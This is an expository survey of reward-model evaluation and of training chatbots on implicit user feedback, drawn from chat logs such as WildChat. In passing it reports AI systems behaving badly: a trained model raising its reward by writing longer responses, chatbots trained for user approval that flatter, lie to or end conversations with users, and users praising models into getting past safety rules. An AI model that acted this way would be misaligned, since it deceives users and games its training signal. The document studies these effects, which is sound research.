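The second variance is 1,600 times smaller, so the minimum is about 12 times as long. Multiplying the scores by a constant doesn't always solve the problem, because most of their range may come from responses that the chatbot would almost never write. For the same reason, a reward model's scores can have high variance for one chatbot and low variance for another.

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained a small chatbot, Pythia-2.8B, with six reward models, using RLOO, a relative of PPO that takes less compute. ArmoRM stood in for human preferences. One of the six ranked every response exactly as ArmoRM did, but the researchers had reduced the variance of its scores to only 0.11. It improved the chatbot much more slowly than less accurate reward models, including one with a variance of 0.63 that ranked only 66% of pairs of the chatbot's own responses correctly.

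Across the six reward models, reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with improvement after one pass through the training prompts. Accuracy on the chatbot's own responses had a correlation of −0.28, but this depends on including the artificial reward model with the squeezed scores. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. Accuracy matters alongside variance because an inaccurate reward model with widely spread scores trains a chatbot quickly in the wrong direction. In longer training, the less accurate reward models stopped improving the chatbot sooner, and some began to make it worse.

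Accuracy may have done relatively well in the Arena experiment partly because Frick and colleagues built their DPO pairs only from each reward model's ranking of 16 responses, so the size of the gaps between scores had no effect. The same nine reward models might have ranked differently with PPO, which uses the scores themselves.

### Harmless errors and bad reasons

Later work has tried to improve on accuracy as a predictor. Shang, Strauss and colleagues argue in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) that some errors shouldn't count against a reward model. Suppose a chatbot's responses to a prompt have an average score of 0.5, and a reward model gives a good response 0.1 and a bad one 0.3. The order is wrong, but training generally makes both less likely because both score below the average. The paper's harm-aware accuracy metric doesn't penalize such errors.

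An error in the reward model's scores can even help training. In one of their simulations, the best response has a true value of 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all others −1. If the chatbot is much more likely to write the mediocre response than the best one, accurate scores lead it to settle on the mediocre response for a long time. When the researchers wrongly scored the mediocre response −1 too, training moved straight to the best one.

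They then trained four small language models with 13 reward models each. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the gains better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with them stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. The trends were similar when they replaced the training prompts with a set based on WildChat, so accuracy wasn't a reliable guide with user prompts either. ArmoRM again stood in for people in the main experiment. It is a rough substitute, matching only 60.6% of Arena users' votes, but another substitute and a GPT judge gave similar results.

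A larger reward model may be harder to exploit. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes training a 7B model with reward models of different sizes. The largest, at 72B parameters, gave the best Arena-Hard results under style control. With the 7B reward model, the model being trained raised its reward mainly by writing longer responses. A higher RewardBench score didn't always mean a better Arena-Hard result. In the Arena experiment, a reward model's size didn't predict how well the trained model did, but those reward models came from many developers and differed in much more than size.

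*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models reflect individual preferences. It reports that its scores correlate much more strongly with best-of-N and PPO results than other benchmarks' scores do.

Some newer reward models are LLM judges that write out their reasons before giving a verdict, so researchers can check the reasons too. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang et al., 2026) gives the example of a user who froze during a presentation. The judge correctly chooses a kind response over a clinical one, but it does so because the kind response has a bulleted list. A chatbot trained with this judge may learn to write more lists instead of showing more sympathy.

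Two judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, were almost equally accurate on three benchmarks. On PPE Human they scored 65.2% and 65.1%. Training Qwen3-8B on Arena prompts with Qwen3-14B as the judge raised its average on eight benchmarks from 53.9 to 59.1. Training it with RRM-32B made it worse, even though the rewards kept rising in both cases. When the judges gave correct verdicts on PPE pairs, Qwen3-14B's reasons were unsound 36.9% of the time and RRM-32B's 62.4%.

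Across all the judges used for training, accuracy on PPE Human had a correlation of only 0.22 with the trained model's average, while the share of pairs where both the verdict and the reasons were right had a correlation of 0.96. The low correlation for accuracy is mostly due to RRM-32B. Without it, the published scores of the other six judges give correlations of 0.65 for accuracy and 0.92 for the combined measure. Checking the reasons still seems to help, but accuracy on user votes looks much more useful than it did with RRM-32B included.

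The check has a weakness with user votes, because nobody recorded why Arena users voted as they did. Lai and colleagues showed Gemini 3 Pro each vote and had it write a reason for it, then had the same model decide whether a judge's reasons matched. When Gemini judged the pairs without seeing the votes, it agreed with only 62.7% of the votes. For many of the others, it must have been explaining a choice it would not have made, and its explanation may have little to do with what the user liked.

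## Finding approval and complaint in chat logs

Arena votes don't include reasons, but people who use a chatbot for their own purposes often explain what is wrong with a response. For example, a user who asks for a plot may then ask for a label on the y-axis. Liu and colleagues treat such messages as implicit feedback in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, meaning approval or dissatisfaction that researchers infer from what a user says or does next rather than from a rating.

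A hired rater can spot an obvious failure as well as the user can. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a yes or no on whether water is wet, gets "YES, water is wet" and complains about the extra words. But a rater, like the LLM judge of the G20 essay, has to guess at anything the prompt leaves out. The user knows what they wanted and, if they asked for code, can run it before replying.

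### Five kinds of feedback

*Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024) sorts users' reactions into one positive and four negative categories. For each category, the table shows the number of real cases found and an invented reply from a user who asked for a three-day plan for Lisbon, starting on Friday.

| Category | Invented reply | Real cases |
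|---|---|---|
| Praise | "Great, that's just what I needed." | 9 |
| Repeating or rephrasing | "What I want is a plan for three days in Lisbon with a toddler." | 37 |
| Pointing out an error, with a correction | "No, I arrive on Friday, not Thursday." | 18 |
| Pointing out an error, without a correction | "That's wrong." | 13 |
| Asking for clarification | "How long does the tram take?" | 24 |

The counts come from the first 300 multi-turn conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M. After the researchers removed offensive and non-English conversations, 223 remained, and 77 of these (35%) contained feedback. The share is much lower in the full log, because about two-thirds of its million conversations have only one user message.

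Complaints outnumber praise by about ten to one. Don-Yehiya and colleagues explain that correcting a model can get the user a better response, while thanking it has less practical use.

Some categories are more useful to a developer than others. A correction is more useful than "That's wrong" because it shows how to fix the response. When a user rephrases a request and the model's next response is better, the two responses can form a preference pair, although the model had a clearer request the second time. Requests for clarification are the hardest to interpret. A question about the tram may mean that the plan was incomplete, or that the user liked it and is working out the details.

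### WildFeedback: from complaints to preference pairs

A complaint identifies a bad response, but a preference pair also needs a better one. *WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used a language model to write the better response.

GPT-4o searched 148,715 multi-turn WildChat conversations for nine signs of satisfaction and nine of dissatisfaction. The signs came from an earlier project in which GPT-4 studied conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Signs of satisfaction include thanks, praise and following the model's advice. Signs of dissatisfaction include asking for a revision, pointing out a factual error and objecting to the style. GPT-4o found dissatisfaction in 13,582 conversations and satisfaction in 5,447.

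Suppose that the response to the Lisbon request is an hour-by-hour schedule, and the user replies, "Too much. Just give me the main sights for each day." The pipeline then works as follows:

1. GPT-4o marks the reply as a sign of dissatisfaction.
2. The conversation up to the schedule, without the complaint, becomes the prompt, and the schedule becomes the rejected response.
3. GPT-4o summarizes what the user wants, perhaps as "The user prefers a short list of main sights."
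4. GPT-4o writes a new response with this summary as an instruction, along with the sentence "The response should be safe." This becomes the chosen response.

The method produced 20,281 pairs. In a second version, a small model such as Llama 3 writes both responses, one with the summary and one without.

The user never saw the chosen response, so the label depends on how GPT-4o interpreted the complaint. Shi and colleagues checked 500 random pairs by giving GPT-4o the summarized preferences and asking which response was better. It favored the chosen response in more than 70% of the pairs it had written, but in only about 50% of those from small models. The researchers discarded the small-model pairs that failed this check and kept all of GPT-4o's.

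The check is weak evidence for GPT-4o's own pairs, because the same model summarized the preferences, wrote a response to fit them and then judged the fit. When people made similar comparisons using the users' preferences, GPT-4o agreed with them 57% of the time, and they agreed with one another 63% of the time.

If the complaint is left out of the prompt, the Lisbon pair would also teach a model to give a short list to anyone who asks for a three-day plan, even though other users might want the schedule. Shi and colleagues hope that individual tastes will average out over thousands of pairs and leave the preferences that most users share. This works only if the people who complain want roughly the same things as those who don't.

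### WildReward: five levels of satisfaction

Peng and colleagues built the WildReward models by labeling single responses with the user's apparent satisfaction, rather than using preference pairs. They used an enlarged version of WildChat and kept only English and Chinese conversations. They also removed requests that involved images, web searches or running code, as well as queries of fewer than five words.

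In a first test, the language model gpt-oss-120b classified about 82% of 10,000 follow-up messages as neutral, 17% as negative and 1% as positive. The researchers then read 200 of the messages. Of the neutral ones, 86% were new requests unrelated to the previous response, and 14% were questions about it.

For the full dataset, gpt-oss-120b used five levels:

| Level | Invented reply to the Lisbon plan | Score |
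|---|---|---|
| Explicit rejection | "This is useless." | 1 |
| Error correction | "You forgot that I arrive on Friday." | 2 |
| Neutral or unclear | "What about restaurants?" | Dropped |
| Positive engagement | "Lovely idea! Could we add a boat trip?" | 3 |
| Explicit satisfaction | "Perfect, thank you." | 4 |

To recover approval hidden in the neutral group, Peng and colleagues then relabeled a neutral message as positive if it came within two turns of an approving one and was similar in meaning. For example, if a user responded to a plan by asking about restaurants, then praised the restaurant suggestions one turn later, the researchers would assume that the user had liked the plan too. This assumption held in 90% of the 20 cases they checked. The step added 12,310 positive labels.

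Next, the researchers looked for complaints about refusals, because a user may well object when a model correctly refuses a harmful request. For each response that a user had rejected or corrected, gpt-oss-120b checked whether the model had refused and whether the request was harmful. The researchers corrected 572 labels as a result. After dropping the remaining neutral messages, they had about 186,000 labeled responses.

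A reward model trained on these labels estimates the probability that a response deserves more than a 1, more than a 2 and more than a 3. Its score is 1 plus the sum of the three probabilities:

R = 1 + P(y > 1) + P(y > 2) + P(y > 3)

If the probabilities are 0.95, 0.70 and 0.05, the response scores 2.70. Each label applies to a single response, so the method doesn't need two responses to the same prompt.

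Approval is far more common in the final data than in the first test, where only about 6% of the messages with a clear opinion were positive. The 12,310 recovered labels enlarged the positive group by 29%, so it must have grown from about 42,000 to about 55,000, nearly 30% of the dataset. Some of the difference probably comes from the "positive engagement" level, which also includes enthusiastic follow-up questions.

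Another likely cause is an instruction in the labeling prompt that lets gpt-oss-120b judge the response itself when the user's message is unclear. The model can then label a very good response as positive engagement and a poor one as explicit rejection. Some labels may therefore reflect a language model's opinion, which the researchers were trying to avoid by using real users' feedback. They don't report how many labels were assigned this way.

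### How often the detectors are right

Precision is the share of the cases a detector flags that are correct, and recall is the share of all real cases that it flags. If a detector marks 10 messages as feedback, 6 of them correctly, and misses 14 other feedback messages, its precision is 60% and its recall is 30%.

| Test | Detector | Looking for | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Don-Yehiya and colleagues | Mixtral 8x7B | Any feedback | 43% | 58% |
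| Liu and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | Any feedback | 61% | 36% |
| Shi and colleagues | GPT-4o | Satisfaction | About 73% | About 73% |
| Shi and colleagues | GPT-4o | Dissatisfaction | 83% | 48% |

The rows can't be used to rank the detectors because the conversations and definitions differ. Don-Yehiya and colleagues ran their detector on all of LMSYS-Chat-1M and extracted 173,859 cases of feedback. At 43% precision, human annotators would accept only about 75,000 of them. Many of the errors are debatable. In one, a user asked the model how it worked and then whether they could make it on their own computer. Mixtral labeled this a request for clarification, while the human annotator considered it a new request.

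The wording of the instructions made a large difference. When the researchers removed the five categories and asked Mixtral for passages that showed how satisfied the user was, it returned 693 passages, and none matched a human label. Many were the users' original requests. Mixtral's confidence ratings didn't help either, because it gave the highest rating to more than 96% of the passages it found.

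In a harder test, Liu and colleagues labeled every user message after the first in 109 conversations and had GPT-4o-mini do the same, using instructions with worked examples. For praise alone, the model's precision was 26% and its recall was 32%.

These figures are rough. The published error counts imply that about two-thirds of the messages contained feedback, but another table in the same paper implies that only about a quarter did. If two-thirds is right, marking every message as feedback would have given 67% precision and missed nothing.

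Estimates of how common feedback is depend heavily on the definition. Liu and colleagues, whose definition includes rephrased requests and questions about missing information, found feedback in the second user message of 30 out of 34 WildChat conversations. Peng and colleagues, who treated anything doubtful as neutral, found a clear opinion in only 18% of follow-ups from the same log.

Newer models would probably do better than these detectors, but some messages are too ambiguous for people to agree on. Shi and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Their expert annotators reached 0.70 on satisfaction but 0.54 on dissatisfaction, and GPT-4o agreed with the final human labels nearly as well, at 0.69 and 0.50.

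All of these tests compare a detector's judgments with those of outsiders who read the same text and can be wrong about what the user felt. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (2026) uses the users' own reports of dissatisfaction, which are a better standard. It finds that users' next messages reveal dissatisfaction "to some extent". Changes from a user's earlier behavior or writing style seem to be a useful clue. A friendly user who switches to three-word commands may be annoyed without saying so, and a detector that checks only for explicit complaints would miss that annoyance.

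### Praise for harmful responses and complaints about refusals

Training a model on user praise can teach it bad behavior, even when the praise is correctly identified. Liu and colleagues took 1,000 prompts that had led to praise, 1,000 that had led to complaints and 1,000 random ones from each of the two logs, and scored them with an automatic toxicity tool. In both logs, the praised group was slightly more toxic than the others. In the examples the researchers read, users often praised a model for answering an inappropriate request instead of refusing. Some LMSYS users who were trying to get around a model's safety rules used praise to encourage it to go further.

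The researchers appear to have used their automatic detector to find these prompts. Most of what it marks as praise isn't praise, so the real difference in toxicity may be larger than they measured.

Prompts whose responses users praised also differ from random prompts in quality and subject. On Liu and colleagues' seven measures of prompt quality, such prompts in LMSYS-Chat-1M averaged 0.181, compared with 0.311 for random prompts. In WildChat, the two averages were close, but the prompts that led to praise scored 0.546 for creativity, compared with 0.236 for random prompts. A training set of praised WildChat responses would therefore contain a lot of creative writing.

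Refusals cause the opposite problem, because a user's complaint can make a correct refusal look like a bad response. Refusals are rare, at about 2.5% of responses in LMSYS-Chat-1M and under 1% in WildChat. Liu and colleagues found them about as often before praise as before complaints, so most complaints must have other causes. But a few mislabeled refusals can still do a lot of damage to a reward model. Peng and colleagues showed this by removing parts of their pipeline and retraining their smaller reward model.

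| Training data | Prefers refusing a harmful request | Prefers answering a harmless one |
|---|---|---|
| Full pipeline | 90.4% | 72.0% |
| Without the recovered positives | 68.3% | 77.5% |
| Without the refusal corrections | 28.5% | 97.0% |
| Without either | 39.7% | 95.5% |

When trained without the 572 refusal corrections, the reward model preferred the harmful response in more than 70% of the pairs where it should have preferred the refusal. The corrections are only 0.3% of the data, but they probably account for much of what the model learns about refusals. If refusals are as rare in this dataset as in the WildChat sample, it contains fewer than 1,900, and the corrections apply to at least 30% of those.

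The corrections also raised the share of harmless requests for which the reward model wrongly preferred a refusal, from 3% to 28% with the full pipeline. A chatbot trained with this reward model could become overcautious. The average of the two accuracies still rose from about 63% to 81%, so the corrections help overall if both kinds of error are equally serious.

WildFeedback relies on the instruction that the new response should be safe, and on OpenAI's moderation tool to remove some conversations. With that instruction, if a user complains about a justified refusal, the chosen response should also be a refusal, perhaps a more polite one. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that these measures can fail.

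### What silence means

Most users don't comment on a response, and researchers disagree about how to interpret this. *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) describes a system that treats a user continuing without correcting the model or repeating a preference as mild approval. The system also raises the score for keywords like "thanks" and "continue" and lowers it for "incorrect" and "redo". Peng and colleagues, by contrast, told their labeling model not to assume that a user who stays on the topic is satisfied.

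Older data support the more cautious approach. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found only 11 cases of negative feedback in 100 conversations with a 2019 chatbot, although annotators had marked 48 errors in them. Users must therefore not have complained about most of the errors.

Missing feedback is an even bigger problem when researchers use clicks instead of words. Many chatbots have a button for copying a response, and copying probably means the user found the response useful. But Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, point out that a satisfied user may read a response and leave without copying it. The chance of this also depends on the request. People often copy a good factual answer into their notes but rarely copy a casual conversation, even one they enjoyed.

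Their method, ImplicitRM, therefore separates whether the user liked the response from whether the user was inclined to act:

copied = liked × active

Each factor is 0 or 1, so a copy requires both. An uncopied response can belong to any of three groups: liked by an inactive user, disliked by an active user, or disliked by an inactive user. The method estimates p, the probability that the user liked the response, and t, the probability that the user was active. Leaving out a tiny constant, the probability that the user liked an uncopied response is:

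w = p(1 − t) / (1 − pt)

The numerator is the chance that the user liked the response but didn't copy it, and the denominator is the chance of no copy for any reason. For a copied response, w is 1. Training then minimizes this loss, averaged over all responses:

loss = −[w log p + (1 − w) log(1 − p)]

An uncopied response counts partly as liked and partly as disliked, in proportions that depend on how likely the user was to copy it.

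Suppose users like 60% of both a chatbot's factual answers and its casual replies. They are active 80% of the time with factual answers and 10% with casual replies. The table shows the expected results for 100 responses of each kind.

| | Factual answers | Casual replies |
|---|---|---|
| Liked and copied | 48 | 6 |
| Liked, user inactive | 12 | 54 |
| Disliked, user active | 32 | 4 |
| Disliked, user inactive | 8 | 36 |
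| Uncopied, total | 52 | 94 |
| w for an uncopied response | 12/52 = 0.23 | 54/94 = 0.57 |

A reward model trained to treat every uncopied response as disliked would estimate that users like 48% of the factual answers and only 6% of the casual replies. ImplicitRM counts each of the 52 uncopied factual answers as 0.23 liked, which adds 12 to the 48 copied ones and gives the correct total of 60. It counts each of the 94 uncopied casual replies as 0.57 liked, which adds 54 to the 6 copied ones and also gives 60.

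The example works because it starts from the right values of p and t, which can't be determined from a log of copies. Users copy 6% of the casual replies, which fits p = 0.6 and t = 0.1 and fits p = 0.1 and t = 0.6 equally well. With the second pair, w is 0.04 and the total comes to 10 liked replies out of 100. That matches the assumption that users like 10% of them, so the calculation wouldn't reveal the mistake.

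Wang and colleagues prove that their estimator is unbiased if the group probabilities are correct, but the proof does not cover how to estimate those probabilities. A developer could ask a small random sample of users for ratings and use the ratings to estimate p separately for each kind of request.

The experiments don't settle the matter, because they use no real clicks. Wang and colleagues took three datasets with explicit ratings and simulated which responses users would copy. On each dataset, ImplicitRM's predictions explained more of the variation in the hidden ratings than any of the 15 alternatives did. But in the simulation as they describe it, users' likelihood of copying a response depended on whether they liked it, not on the kind of request, so the experiments didn't test the difference between factual answers and casual replies that motivated the method.

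The method also treats every copy as approval. Wang and colleagues mention accidental clicks as an exception. Copying code is probably a more common one, since people have to copy a program to find out whether it runs.

Written feedback has a similar gap, but complaints are the more common signal. Shi and colleagues warn that WildFeedback probably overrepresents dissatisfied users, and neither pipeline adjusts for who chooses to comment. An adjustment like ImplicitRM's would need to estimate how likely a dissatisfied user is to complain, which probably varies by task. Someone who needs working code has a strong reason to report an error, while someone who asked for a joke may just close the window.

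Researchers could also record mouse and eye movements, which provide data even on computer users who never comment on a response or copy from it. Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, tracked the mouse movements of 59 paid Mechanical Turk workers and used webcams to estimate where they looked while reading responses to 1,336 questions. Adding these signals raised a reward model's accuracy from 55% to 64%. However, ordinary chatbot users might not agree to webcam tracking.

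## What training on user feedback does to a model

Developers can train a reward model on user feedback and then use that model to train a chatbot, or they can turn users' complaints directly into training examples. Both approaches have raised chatbots' scores, but in one experiment the benefit of using complaints depended on whether the test prompts were authored or came from users. Training too hard for users' approval has produced chatbots that flatter people, lie to them or end conversations early.

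### Learning from levels of satisfaction

Peng and colleagues trained WildReward on WildChat users' reactions, using four levels of satisfaction. To score a response, WildReward estimates the probability that it exceeds each of the first three levels, then adds 1 to the sum. For example, probabilities of 0.95, 0.70 and 0.05 give a score of 2.70.

Training treats the three probabilities as answers to three yes-or-no questions and minimizes this loss:

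loss = −Σ [zₖ ln P(y > k) + (1 − zₖ) ln(1 − P(y > k))]

The sum runs over k = 1, 2 and 3. Here y is the response's actual level, and zₖ is 1 if y is above k and 0 if it isn't. For the probabilities above, the loss depends on the actual level as follows:

| Actual level | Calculation | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −ln 0.05 − ln 0.30 − ln 0.95 | 4.25 |
| 2 | −ln 0.95 − ln 0.30 − ln 0.95 | 1.31 |
| 3 | −ln 0.95 − ln 0.70 − ln 0.95 | 0.46 |
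| 4 | −ln 0.95 − ln 0.70 − ln 0.05 | 3.40 |

These probabilities give level 3 a 65% chance and levels 1 and 4 a 5% chance each. An ordinary classifier treats the levels as unrelated categories, so its loss would be the same for levels 1 and 4. The ordinal loss is higher for level 1 because level 1 is further from level 3.

The larger WildReward model, with 8 billion parameters, had mixed results against the eight conventional reward models that Peng and colleagues tested.

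| Test | WildReward-8B | Range of the eight others |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 86.0 | 84.8–95.1 |
| RM-Bench, easy | 83.5 | 70.5–92.2 |
| RM-Bench, normal | 78.4 | 71.5–80.0 |
| RM-Bench, hard | 69.7 | 42.1–62.8 |
| PPE Human | 62.5 | 59.2–64.6 |
| PPE Correctness | 65.6 | 60.6–64.4 |
| JudgeBench | 66.0 | 59.7–70.2 |

WildReward beats only Athene-RM-8B on RewardBench, but it leads on PPE Correctness by 1.2 points and on the hard pairs of RM-Bench by almost 7. In RM-Bench's easy pairs, unlike the hard ones, the correct response also has the more attractive style. The 70B Nemotron reward model's accuracy falls from 92.2% on the easy pairs to 47.8% on the hard ones, while WildReward's falls only from 83.5% to 69.7%, so WildReward must depend much less on style.

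Peng and colleagues attribute the result to real users complaining about long, wrong answers. The base model may also have helped, because WildReward is built on Qwen3, which is newer than the models behind WildReward's competitors. The researchers did not train Qwen3 on conventional preference pairs for comparison.

A conventional reward model learns only which of two responses to the same prompt is better, so its scores for different prompts may not be comparable. WildReward learns from single responses, which should make its scores more consistent. On 948 WildChat responses held out from training, its scores separated liked from disliked responses better than the conventional models' did. But this test favors WildReward, because the same pipeline labeled its training data and the test responses.

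### More users and better training

Feedback from many people seems more useful than the same amount from a few. Peng and colleagues built pairs of training sets of equal size, one with ten times as many users as the other. The set with more users always produced the better reward model. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, found the same when they compared a chatbot trained on conversations from 1,268 users with one trained on a similar amount of data from 10.

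Neither experiment shows why having more users helped. Ten heavy users return to the same subjects, so a set with more users also has more varied prompts. That variety might explain the improvement even if everyone had the same preferences.

Peng and colleagues then used WildReward to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on 20,000 prompts from an instruction dataset. In the offline version, Llama generated four responses to each prompt before training, and the responses that WildReward scored highest and lowest formed a preference pair. In the online version, Llama generated eight new responses to each prompt during training, so the pairs reflected its current behavior.

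| Training | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.7 | 33.1 | 55.7 | 58.1 |
| Offline, WildReward | 80.9 | 33.8 | 55.4 | 58.6 |
| Online, ArmoRM | 80.6 | 37.9 | 57.7 | 60.4 |
| Online, WildReward | 82.1 | 41.3 | 63.5 | 62.6 |

Online training with WildReward improved results on both authored and user prompts, with the largest gains on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, where LLM judges grade the responses. Offline training barely helped. Peng and colleagues suggest this is because fixed pairs of responses stop matching what the chatbot writes as it changes during training, though the offline version also had half as many responses to choose from.

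ArmoRM, the only conventional reward model in this comparison, is a fairly weak baseline. When Frick and colleagues had Arena users judge chatbots trained with nine reward models, the chatbots trained with the two Athene models did better than the one trained with ArmoRM. Training with Athene would show whether user feedback adds anything to the best conventional data of the time.

### Complaints that help on one test and hurt on another

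Liu and colleagues, who had studied feedback in both WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, tested whether a complaint's content is useful for training. They had GPT-4o-mini write new responses to requests that had led to complaints, first given only the request, and then given the original response and the complaint as well.

GPT-4o-mini might write another full schedule for the user who wanted only Lisbon's main sights if it were given just the request, but a short list if it were also given the complaint. The training example then pairs the original request with the short list and leaves out the complaint.

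Liu and colleagues trained two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, to imitate the new responses. As a control, they also trained both models on GPT-4o-mini's responses to random requests. Each training set had 20,000 conversations, and the published scores are averages over five training runs. They tested the models on the 80 authored questions in MT-Bench and 500 randomly chosen user prompts from WildBench, and GPT-4 judged the answers to both.

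| Training data | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.01 |
| LMSYS, random requests | 6.37 | 6.02 | 28.90 | 49.02 |
| LMSYS, complaint not shown | 6.53 | 5.87 | 28.65 | 48.97 |
| LMSYS, complaint shown | 6.68 | 5.86 | 24.47 | 41.47 |
| WildChat, random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.74 | 56.16 |
| WildChat, complaint not shown | 6.38 | 5.77 | 27.97 | 51.66 |
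| WildChat, complaint shown | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.38 | 31.80 |

With WildChat data, showing GPT-4o-mini the complaints raised Vicuna's MT-Bench score from 6.38 to 6.86 but lowered its WildBench score from 27.97 to 23.38, below its score without this training. Mistral also gained on MT-Bench, but its WildBench score fell from 51.66 to 31.80. That was still far above its score before training, because any kind of training on GPT-4o-mini's responses helped Mistral a great deal.

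A developer who tested these models only on the authored questions would have used the complaints, but the results on the user prompts favored leaving them out. Results with the LMSYS data were similar, except that Mistral's MT-Bench score didn't change.

Simply choosing requests that had led to complaints made much less difference than using the complaints' content. On MT-Bench, this selection slightly helped Vicuna and slightly hurt Mistral, whichever log the requests came from. Liu and colleagues count three improvements in four MT-Bench comparisons, but their published scores show only two. All four WildBench scores fell, but only Mistral's drop with WildChat data was statistically significant.

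Liu and colleagues also trained both models with KTO, a method that learns from single responses marked good or bad. Responses that users had praised counted as good, and those they had complained about counted as bad. Vicuna's MT-Bench scores hardly changed, but its WildBench score fell to 21.33 with LMSYS data and 24.29 with WildChat data.

### Why the two tests disagree

Liu and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that training on users' complaints helps with MT-Bench's easier tasks but not with WildBench's harder ones. WildBench prompts are longer, averaging 499 tokens to MT-Bench's 92, but their complexity ratings are only slightly higher. The paper doesn't report separate scores for easy and hard WildBench tasks, which would test this explanation most directly.

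The other explanation is that WildBench's requests are clear and detailed, and a model that has learned to guess unspoken wishes follows such requests less closely. Another experiment by Liu and colleagues supports this. They had a reward model compare the responses GPT-4o-mini wrote to the same requests with and without seeing the complaint.

| Log | Complaint-based response preferred, complaint visible | Complaint-based response preferred, complaint hidden |
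|---|---|---|
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 48% | 19% |
| WildChat | 44% | 9% |

The requests were the same in both columns, so their difficulty can't explain the drop. The new responses fit the complaints much better than they fit the original requests. The models didn't see the complaints in training either, so they learned to give responses that didn't fit the requests they saw. Mistral's results are consistent with this. It lost 20 points on WildBench after training on the WildChat responses, which fit the requests worst, and 7.5 after training on the LMSYS responses.

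Even with the complaint visible, the complaint-based responses won slightly less than half the time, so poor fit to the request doesn't fully explain their losses. Some may have been bad rewrites. GPT-4o-mini had seen the earlier conversation and may sometimes have supplied only the missing part, such as the code for a graph label, instead of a complete answer.

Different grading instructions don't explain the reversal, because the main results for both tests use MT-Bench's judge prompt. When Liu and colleagues graded the WildChat versions of Vicuna with WildBench's own prompt, using complaints again lowered the score, from 4.80 to 0.1.

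The reversal therefore probably depends on how much a prompt leaves unspecified, not on who wrote it. MT-Bench's questions are short, and a model that guesses what people usually want can do well on them. Testing the same models on vague user prompts and detailed authored ones would settle the question.

### Preference pairs from complaints

Shi and colleagues also used GPT-4o to write responses that took complaints into account, but they trained on preference pairs. For WildFeedback, they trained small models to imitate the preferred responses, then used DPO on the pairs. For comparison, they trained the same models on UltraFeedback, a dataset with prompts from instruction collections. GPT-4o wrote new responses to those prompts and chose the better ones. GPT-4 Turbo judged the models' responses on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, and GPT-4o judged them on MT-Bench.

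| Model and training data | AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi 3, no further training | 24.3 | 15.4 | 7.32 |
| Phi 3, WildFeedback | 34.9 | 32.4 | 7.75 |
| Phi 3, UltraFeedback | 32.5 | 30.5 | 7.68 |
| Llama 3, no further training | 22.9 | 20.6 | 7.10 |
| Llama 3, WildFeedback | 34.2 | 32.9 | 7.57 |
| Llama 3, UltraFeedback | 32.2 | 32.6 | 7.49 |
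| Qwen 2, no further training | 28.7 | 24.9 | 7.55 |
| Qwen 2, WildFeedback | 39.4 | 27.9 | 7.60 |
| Qwen 2, UltraFeedback | 40.6 | 27.6 | 7.66 |

Training on WildFeedback improved all three models on both authored and user prompts, but training on UltraFeedback helped almost as much, so most of the gain seems to come from GPT-4o's responses rather than users' complaints. Shi and colleagues write that WildFeedback consistently did better, and it did in 19 of 24 comparisons, counting raw AlpacaEval win rates and the versions for which each small model wrote its own training responses.

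WildFeedback's advantage was larger on its own test of 540 requests. Shi and colleagues grouped held-out requests by subject and preference, then chose the most typical ones from each group so that unusual tastes wouldn't dominate. GPT-4o preferred the Llama 3 model trained on WildFeedback in 45.5% of comparisons and the one trained on UltraFeedback in 38.8%. When GPT-4o's prompt also included a summary of what the users had wanted, the WildFeedback model's share rose to 50.8%.

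GPT-4o wrote those summaries, the training responses and the verdicts, so this is weak evidence about the users themselves. Shi and colleagues also didn't test responses that GPT-4o wrote to the same requests without seeing the complaints. Such a control exposed the problem in Liu and colleagues' experiment.

### Judging responses for a particular user

Jin and colleagues, at Meta, did include this control, and training on complaints helped on user prompts. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to rewrite responses that had led to complaints in WildChat, then used DPO to train the same model to prefer each rewrite to the original. Another method used no complaints. Instead, it used the reward model Athene-RM-8B to choose among 64 responses, given a profile of the user that a language model had written from earlier conversations.

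For the user-based test, OpenAI's o3 read the earlier conversations of 100 held-out users and judged how each user would rate the trained model's response against ChatGPT's original response. GPT-4 Turbo judged the responses on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard.

| Training | User-based test | AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5 | 20.9 | 21.3 |
| Rewrites without complaints | 46.3 | 34.7 | 50.0 |
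| Rewrites using complaints | 52.0 | 35.2 | 51.2 |
| Athene without user profiles | 47.9 | 77.0 | 64.4 |
| Athene with user profiles | 51.3 | 77.9 | 64.3 |

Using complaints added 5.7 points on the user-based test but about one point or less on the other two. This fits the explanation that complaints teach a model to guess what users want but don't say. The o3 judge had each user's history and could reward a good guess, while WildBench's judge could only compare the response with the request.

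Jin and colleagues also filtered their data differently, discarding rewrites that a conventional reward model scored lower than the original response. This probably removed many poor rewrites of the kind that Liu and colleagues trained on. Without any quality filtering, the gain on the user-based test shrank from 23.4 points to 2.5, so users' complaints alone were not enough to produce the larger gain.

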